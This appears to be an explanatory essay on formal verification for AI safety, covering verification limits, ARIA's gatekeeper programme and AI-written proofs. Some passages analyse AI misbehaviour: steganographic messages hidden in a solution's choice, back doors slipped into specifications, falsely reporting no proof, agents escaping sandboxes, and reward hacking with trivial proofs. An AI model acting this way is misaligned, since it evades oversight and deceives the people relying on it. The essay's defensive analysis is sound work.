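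Comparing Kimi K3 with the transformers in VNN-COMP is fairer, and less favourable to verification. The two in the competition's dedicated transformer benchmark have about 70,000 parameters each, a forty-millionth of Kimi K3's total. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers also made them easier to verify by giving them only two or three layers, whereas Kimi K3 has 93. A few other VNN-COMP benchmarks contain transformers, but none of these has more than 68 million parameters.

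Adding hardware only partly solves the memory problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a 4-gigabyte network with about a billion weights. Computing bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 27 gigabytes, and dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the load on each. But when the verifier also used branch and bound, the adjustable slopes it stored for every neuron became the main use of memory, so dividing up the weights was no longer enough.

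A proof about a model's weights also stops applying when the weights change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing the weights in October 2026. Any proof about the earlier version would have needed repeating.

Even with unlimited memory, a verifier needs a specification of which inputs to cover. For an image, these can be all the pictures within a small distance of it, but text has no obvious equivalent. Deleting one word from "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" reverses its meaning, while "penicillin is fine for her" shares only two words with it and means much the same. The boxes that Komendantskaya and colleagues drew around a sentence's paraphrases may also contain a sentence with the opposite meaning, in which case proving that the network treats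 everything in the box alike would prove that it makes a mistake.

Proofs about single outputs also give little assurance about an agent that takes hundreds of actions. Reading a salary file, summarising it and emailing a contractor may each be acceptable, even though together they leak the salaries. Each action also changes the agent's next input. Once the agent opens a web page, the page's text becomes part of that input, and a proof about inputs close to the original request no longer applies.

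For some controllers, verifiers can prove safety over any number of steps. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, they must prove for nine control tasks that a machine starting in a safe region never leaves it. Those machines have two to six state variables, and their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. Engineers also supply equations for how each machine moves, but nobody has equations for what happens after an AI agent doing office work sends an email.

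Hatfield-Dodds adds that treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant". That goes too far, since some verifiers account for rounding in their bounds. The French tool PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Checking outputs instead of weights

The best reply to the argument from scale is to reject its second premise. Instead of verifying the weights, engineers can verify the software around the model, or a small program that checks the model's output. For example, a verified operating system can keep an agent out of a folder regardless of how many parameters the agent has.

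*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of a framework discussed below, describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. It pairs a powerful, unverified controller with a simple backup. Before each step, a checker predicts whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety if the powerful controller carried on. If not, the backup takes over. The checker looks only a couple of steps ahead, but it repeats the check at every step, so the protection lasts for the whole run.

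A very capable model might try to hide messages in the solutions it submits to the checker. Suppose it plans each day's deliveries and the checker would accept any of 1,024 timetables. By choosing among them, the model could send an accomplice a ten-bit message every day, since $2^{10}=1024$. The essay proposes requiring a proof that the checker would accept only one solution. The model can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few useful tasks have exactly one acceptable answer, so the essay also suggests the weaker requirement of limiting how much information the choice can carry.

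Checkers work best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a timetable or a program that comes with its own proof. They don't have this advantage with tasks like writing a letter to a landlord. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but expects learned systems to remain better at many tasks, and someone will have to manage the risks of those systems. Banning agents doesn't solve the problem either, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says.

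### The argument from imperfect world models

A checker that predicts whether a backup can recover needs a world model, the mathematical description of the environment that a proof assumes. The second argument is that no proof can guarantee safety from AI's most serious dangers, because every proof about behaviour in the world depends on a world model and nobody can build one accurate enough for those dangers.

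Andrew Dickson made this case in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally verified software. The proof covered bugs in the program, but not the descent itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating that fifth would still leave a typical mission with about a 40 per cent chance of failure.

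Dickson's main targets were stronger claims, including Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal for provably safe DNA synthesis machines. Dickson argued that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. The starting conditions are also infeasible to measure, since mapping a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the proof would require quantum chemistry.

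A buyer would also have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware for this, which would shift much of the trust to the hardware manufacturer.

Both critics had in mind the framework set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world, and that the time might be better spent working out directly what could go wrong.

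In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network estimates the distance to a vehicle from a camera image. Nobody can write down the set of all realistic images, so the designers trained a second network to generate images from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. A verifier can check the two networks together over ranges of those five numbers, which is much easier than covering thousands of pixels. But if the generator never produces fog, the proof does not cover fog, and only a comparison with real photographs can reveal the omission.

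### Safety margins, monitoring and restricted conditions

Moving a problem is progress if the new version is easier to check, and engineers do this all the time. Take a warehouse robot that travels at 2 metres per second and must be able to stop within 1 metre once its brakes engage. From speed $v$, with deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The engineers do not know $a$ for every patch of floor, but in tests they have always measured between 2 and 4 metres per second squared. If the model allows any value in that range, the worst case is exactly 1 metre, and the proof holds whatever the true value is. Like the conservative model that a shield needs, this model is a sound over-approximation, which must include the truth but need not be exact.

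The range might still be wrong, so a monitor can measure the deceleration at every stop and halve the robot's speed if the figure falls close to 2. At 1 metre per second, the robot can stop within a metre even if $a$ drops to 0.5. The operating rules can also keep the robot away from the icy loading bay. These precautions don't cover the first stop on a newly wet floor, because the monitor has not yet measured a stop there.

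They also change the overall risk. Let $p$ be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the model is right, $w$ the probability that the model is wrong, and $h$ the probability of harm if it is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le p + w\,h.$$

Suppose a proof puts the probability of harm at $p=10^{-9}$ if the model is right, and the model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Without a backup, $h$, the probability of harm if the model is wrong, could be as high as 1. The total risk would then be about $10^{-3}$, a million times the proved figure. A monitor and backup that prevent harm in 99 out of 100 such cases would reduce the total to about $10^{-5}$. Proving a smaller $p$ would barely change either total.

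Dickson took the framework's supporters to be claiming failure rates of zero, and Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can include a probability. A verifier might prove, for example, that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating. Dickson had anticipated part of this reply, noting that even a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less useful than a guarantee. A far smaller figure would be useful, but only if people had equally good reason to trust the model behind it.

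Over-approximation also partly answers the argument about DNA. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes checking each protein that a virus carries against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus cannot infect a person, and the check does not require simulating a human body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the essay concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. The check covers only one route to harm, and Dickson mentions another, which is inserting the sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

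The engineers' reply works where people can set trustworthy limits on what the environment will do, notice in time when it exceeds them, and switch to something safe. A warehouse robot, for example, can stop. An electricity grid depends on millions of people, but their behaviour averages out. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and they act independently, the standard deviation of total demand is 0.1 per cent of its average. A heatwave raises demand in many homes at once, so the model has to include the weather.

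A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that assumes a person might do anything after reading a message is trivially sound, but a checker that relied on it would block every message, because any of them might lead to disaster. A less cautious model might omit the one reader whom a message persuades to do something terrible. The essay accepts much of this and describes its approach as unsuited to chatbots and to problems that depend on individual people's actions. It also excludes AI systems able to discover and exploit new physical principles, since no existing world model would contain those principles.

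Another critic, commenting on the same essay, called the idea of useful sound over-approximations "risible". This critic thought monitoring was excellent, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The warehouse robot is a counterexample to both criticisms, because its over-approximation is useful and its monitor checks the assumption that the guarantee depends on.

AI may make world models quicker to write. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with the harder work of modelling before superintelligence. Language models have since become much better at turning exact statements into formal ones. However, a biological model also needs measurements, which better mathematics does not supply.

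### Undecidability

The third argument is based on a theorem that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something harmful. An AI system is a program, so according to this argument, nobody can prove one safe.

The theorem is correct, and its proof is short. Suppose a checker correctly reports, for any program, whether that program will ever delete a company's records. A programmer could then write a program $D$ that runs the checker on $D$. If the report is "safe", $D$ deletes the records, and if it is "unsafe", $D$ stops without touching them. Either way the report is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

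*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several related results. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always determine at run time whether an action will cause harm. Ayushi Agarwal proved a similar result in 2026 for alignment properties of any AI architecture that can carry out every possible computation. For one simplified type of transformer, verification is possible in principle but EXPSPACE-complete, meaning the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

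These theorems rule out a universal procedure but not a proof about a particular system, and Großmann acknowledges that they describe the worst case. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, but in 1949 he proved that his own factorial program stops. Checking temporal-logic formulas is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Model checkers still do it routinely, partly because the formulas engineers write tend to be short.

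A practical checker can return "unknown" for $D$, and a company can refuse to run any program with that result. It can apply the same policy to code that an AI agent writes by requiring a proof with each program. Checking a supplied proof is routine and always finishes. However, the company will reject some safe programs because the agent could not find a proof.

A network's design can greatly affect how hard it is to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Designers can also choose structures that allow fast verification, such as two-level lattice networks. VNN-COMP includes examples of these with up to 67 million parameters, although they have only two inputs.

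Some advocates of provable safety mistakenly cite Gödel's completeness theorem as showing that every safe system has a proof of its safety. The theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from a set of axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some programs never do harm even though the chosen axioms cannot prove it. A network not designed to be verified may also have no safety proof short enough to find.

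### The same arguments applied to robots

Robot control software is also a program, so undecidability applies to it as much as to language models. Undecidability therefore cannot explain why verification seemed worthwhile for robots but not for language models.

Robots also have imperfect world models. Webster and colleagues' model overstated the distance between two passing aircraft compared with a detailed simulator. Their study still found the fuel bug that simulated flights had missed, because finding it did not require an accurate model of the airspace.

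The argument from scale partly applies to robots. The model checker AJPF could not handle a whole platoon of vehicles, and the neural network that processes a robot's camera images may be too large to verify. So engineers divided the platoon problem into smaller models, and on the nuclear inspection robot they gave a small verified agent the power to stop the machine. The same approach can prevent a language model from accessing a folder. It works less well for what the model writes to people, because nobody can list every harmful message in advance or undo its effect on someone who has read it.

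## Programmes that brought the two fields together

Seventeen people from both fields wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 framework that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticised. They included Joar Skalse, who had helped to define reward hacking, and Stuart Russell, as well as Alessandro Abate of Oxford, Clark Barrett of the Stanford constraint solver and Sanjit Seshia, who had co-written Berkeley's agenda for verified AI. The paper cites the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, Sam Staton of Oxford and a 1984 paper on CSP that Hoare co-wrote, all in one sentence about how to model people. David Dalrymple, one of the framework's two lead authors, was also starting a £59 million programme at the government research agency ARIA to put such ideas into practice.

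### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a proved limit on the probability that it does not. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. This guarantee is much weaker, because the estimate may still be far off when the computation stops.

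Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as proofs of local robustness do. But the safety of a command to a battery, for example, depends on what the rest of the power grid does next. The framework ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if built.

| Level | World model | Example for a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A controller trained on past data and switched on |
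| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the grid's frequency |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | A learned model that engineers compare with their own equations |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations that grid engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | The same equations, with a proof that they follow from physical laws |
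| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never orders more than 1.5 gigawatts" |

One model can mix levels. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover every one. A model of a power grid, for example, might assume only that each household's power use stays between two limits.

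A second scale, for specifications, runs from 0 (none) to 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts). At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language, and AI companies' published guidelines are close to this level. Level 3 covers hand-written rules about limited properties, such as a rule that a robot must never touch the stairs. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine what some of its terms mean. For example, "never hit a pedestrian" would depend on a network that recognises pedestrians.

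Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This is not very convincing, because the AI's model might be spread over billions of weights that nobody can audit, and a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The second reply is better. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down.

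### A gatekeeper for a power grid

ARIA's programme was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps another AI's actions within agreed limits for a given application (Dalrymple, 2024, *Safeguarded AI*). One suggested demonstration was balancing an electricity grid.

Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to control a group of large batteries. The British grid runs at 50 hertz. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls until something replaces the missing power. The specification requires that the frequency never drop below 49.5 hertz.

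First, a frontier model helps grid engineers to write the world model. Its main equation is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{50\,L}{2E},$$

where $L$ is the missing power in gigawatts and $E$ is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds. If $L$ is 1.5 and $E$ is 150, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second and reaches the limit in two seconds. The stored energy varies during the day, so the engineers allow any value from 100 to 200. They also assume that the grid loses at most one station at a time, and that no station supplies more than 1.5 gigawatts. In the worst case, the frequency then falls by 0.375 hertz per second.

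Next, the developers train a network that is small and regular enough to verify. It uses the frequency and its rate of change to set how much power the batteries supply. If the batteries take half a second to react and then increase their output steadily over one second until they replace all the missing power, the total shortfall is the same as losing the whole station's output for one second. The frequency therefore falls by at most 0.375 hertz, to 49.625 hertz.

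A second AI component searches for a proof that the network gives the right order for every reading the model allows, and that the batteries' response then keeps the frequency above the limit. A small, separately verified program checks the resulting proof certificate. If the batteries took a full second to react, the frequency could fall by 0.5625 hertz and no valid certificate would exist. The search might instead produce a counterexample in which the largest station fails when the stored energy is lowest. The engineers could then buy faster batteries or keep more generators spinning.

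Dalrymple contrasts this proof with the usual tests of AI models, which try a finite set of questions. The proof covers every level of stored energy between 100 and 200, including levels nobody has tested, but it does not cover the loss of two stations at once. That happened in August 2019, when a gas power station and an offshore wind farm both failed after a lightning strike and about a million British customers lost power.

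Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such gaps. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong in each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the chance of a mistake is one in 100,000 each hour, this bound is about 92 per cent over a year. A grid operator would want a much higher figure, so the batteries would also need a monitor and a conventional backup.

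### ARIA's original plan

ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the document behind the programme, cites the neural network competition VNN-COMP and a review of probabilistic model checking by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker. It also cites sources from the alignment side, such as OpenAI's plans for aligning superintelligence and the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

Dalrymple organised the programme to refute three claims. The first was that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. A theory and software strand would address this with tools that let experts in fields such as power grids or epidemics write their own models and connect them, so that a lockdown in the epidemic model changes demand in the grid model. The second was that a provably safe AI could not compete economically, which a machine-learning strand would test in simulation. The third was that nobody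 would use such a system even if it worked, so the programme aimed to have an organisation put one into service.

The programme's larger political aim was to make rival AI developers willing to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple used a simplified model to consider whether they would agree to this. In the model, no developer wants the agreement if people expect the necessary research to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, so that each developer would prefer to join provided the others did. The figures are illustrative, but this reasoning is why the programme aimed for a persuasive demonstration as well as new mathematics.

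ARIA funded 22 theory projects, which brought in much of the British verification community. The table lists eight of them, with their status on ARIA's *Funded projects* page in September 2026.

| Lead | Institution | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohad Kammar | Edinburgh | The core mathematical language for models and specifications | Closed |
| Alessandro Abate | Oxford | Formal certification of AI agents | Active |
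| Sam Staton | Oxford | Probability theory for combining models | Active |
| Nobuko Yoshida | Oxford | Specifying how distributed systems communicate | Closed |
| Radu Calinescu | York | Modelling and verifying systems that involve chance | Active |
| Mirco Giacobbe | Birmingham | Supermartingale certificates for temporal logic | Active |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey | Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde | A logic for verified machine learning | Active |
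| Vanessa Kosoy | ALTER, a non-profit | A mathematical theory of learning agents, for alignment | Closed |

Many of the other projects use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. The researchers hope it will let them combine models written in different notations without losing the guarantees proved about each part. Kosoy's project was the clearest case of an alignment theorist working beside them, though having the same funder and task does not guarantee shared results. Most of the projects were about the languages and certificates a gatekeeper would need, and few concerned language models directly.

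### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give the machine-learning strand to a single British organisation, but it cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA would probably have chosen no team. Frontier models were improving faster than expected, and many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop now seemed likely to appear without ARIA's money. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

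The agency later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, but let the first-round projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. This matters to the original plan because a gatekeeper can restrain an AI only if the people running the AI use it, and anyone can run a downloaded model such as Kimi K3 without one.

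Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, set out the new plan. The £18 million meant for machine learning went to the mathematical tools. An international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would aim to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI agents were producing software much faster than people could check it, and the tools should let those agents prove their software correct.

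The tools are meant for AI agents working in parallel. Each agent would keep its own copy of a shared store of models and proofs, try different approaches, and save a theorem only if a checker accepted its proof. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, using software that points out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another strand is about how the people affected should settle questions that no proof can answer, such as how much risk is acceptable.

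By November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. HACMS, an American military programme, set a good precedent for this choice. Verified components in that programme, including the microkernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027, and in May Ammann had not decided whether to hold another call for applications before then.

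Some work on physical systems continues. A team led by the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. But ARIA changed course before testing the second and third of its original claims on the scale it had planned. It abandoned the gatekeeper strategy because external circumstances had changed, so the decision is not evidence that a gatekeeper for a power grid would fail, though nobody has shown that one would work.

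### AI-written proofs

The new plan depends on AI greatly reducing the work of writing proofs, and there is strong evidence that it can. An earlier essay from Galois, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps of a proof by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (May 2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of programming problems in which the AI has to write a specification, a program, and a proof that the two match. It solved 98.1 per cent of the problems from start to finish.

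In that study, Sosso and colleagues considered 98.8 per cent of Claude's specifications arguably valid, but only 81.3 per cent also passed the benchmark's test of equivalence to a reference specification. For about one problem in six, a person therefore had to judge whether the specification was right, even though the problems were short exercises with known answers.

In mathematics, the specification is often the easy part. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2, and anyone can check that a formal version matches it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, largely by itself. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial, who had begun a multi-year project to do the same,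 called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

Software already in use is harder to verify because nobody wrote it with proof in mind. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's security researchers worked with Theorem, a verification company. Dino Distefano, one of the researchers, had earlier worked with Peter O'Hearn in London on the verification tools that Facebook adopted.

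The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. In fuzzing, a small program passes a stream of varied inputs to a library and watches for crashes. Each of these small programs already contains a rough specification, since the library is not supposed to crash on any input, and the researchers converted it into a formal one:

$$\forall x\;\big(|x| < 64\text{ MB} \;\rightarrow\; \textit{run}(x) \text{ exits normally}\big).$$

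A fuzzer may try billions of values of $x$. The proof covers every possible input below 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means that the program does not crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library.

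Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, so the proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length in its headline. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, a figure from the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). The theorem prover Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody needs to read them.

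Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. A buffer overflow lets input spill into memory reserved for something else.

Checking Sizewell B's software had taken a large team about four years. Comparing that with Claude's work overstates Claude's achievement, because the Sizewell team had to show that the software did what its designers intended, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program does not crash. An image library that always returned a blank picture could still be proved not to crash. OpenNET reports one proof that goes further, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format. Such proofs need a specification of correct behaviour, which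 most libraries lack.

The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a processor design. Most phones and servers use other processors, on which the same library compiles to different instructions. The proofs don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call, either.

It is easy to exaggerate what such a result establishes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages and received 16 sets of fixes after a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, regard this as an excellent way to find bugs. But Claude chose what to model and what to prove, so a successful proof does not show that the software is correct. They conclude that specification and modelling have replaced proof as the bottleneck.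 Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made verification mainstream, but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system verified.

Views about what is feasible may quickly become outdated. In June 2026, four months before Anthropic's study, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of what formal-methods researchers considered important and tractable.

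### Verified products and aligned models

Suppose an AI agent writes a firewall for a water company and a proof that the firewall blocks every message from an unapproved sender. If a checker accepts the proof, the company can rely on that property whether the agent was aligned, careless or malicious, just as users of a Lyapunov certificate don't need to trust the neural network that found it. Training a model to be honest cannot provide this safety benefit with the same confidence.

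However, the proof covers only the firewall, not the agent's own behaviour. The agent might have copied the company's passwords while writing the firewall. It might also have drafted the specification. If it added an exception for "maintenance" traffic and an engineer missed it, the proof would be valid but the firewall would have a back door. When AI writes hundreds of thousands of lines of proof to support a one-page specification, a dishonest agent's best opportunity is in the specification.

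The programme assumes that AI agents can greatly help with formal methods without anyone trusting them blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The thesis leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. The programme therefore depends on some success in alignment. An agent could also fail to help in ways no checker would notice, for example by reporting that it could find no proof for a design it wanted the company to abandon.

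The original gatekeeper came closer to alignment than the later version because it was meant to govern what an AI did in the world. But it would have limited the AI's effects without establishing what the AI was trying to do. Dalrymple and colleagues say their guarantee can hold even if the system inside cannot be interpreted. In the terms used for the office agent, both versions of the programme enforce partial specifications, the later one mostly on software.

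One way verified software bears directly on alignment is containment. The agents that escaped from their test environment in summer 2026 got out through software. A sandbox with a proof that no program inside it can open an outside connection would remove that route, if the proof's model of the hardware were right. At least one of ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects is about containing agents.

Dalrymple also argued in ARIA's 2025 interview that proof checkers would give AI companies a training signal that is much harder to hack than ordinary tests, since a program has to be correct in every case, not just the tested ones. A model that returns memorised answers to the tests would fail. This works as long as someone else writes the specification, because a model that is rewarded for every proved program and can choose what to prove could earn the same reward with trivial proofs, such as that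 an empty list is sorted.
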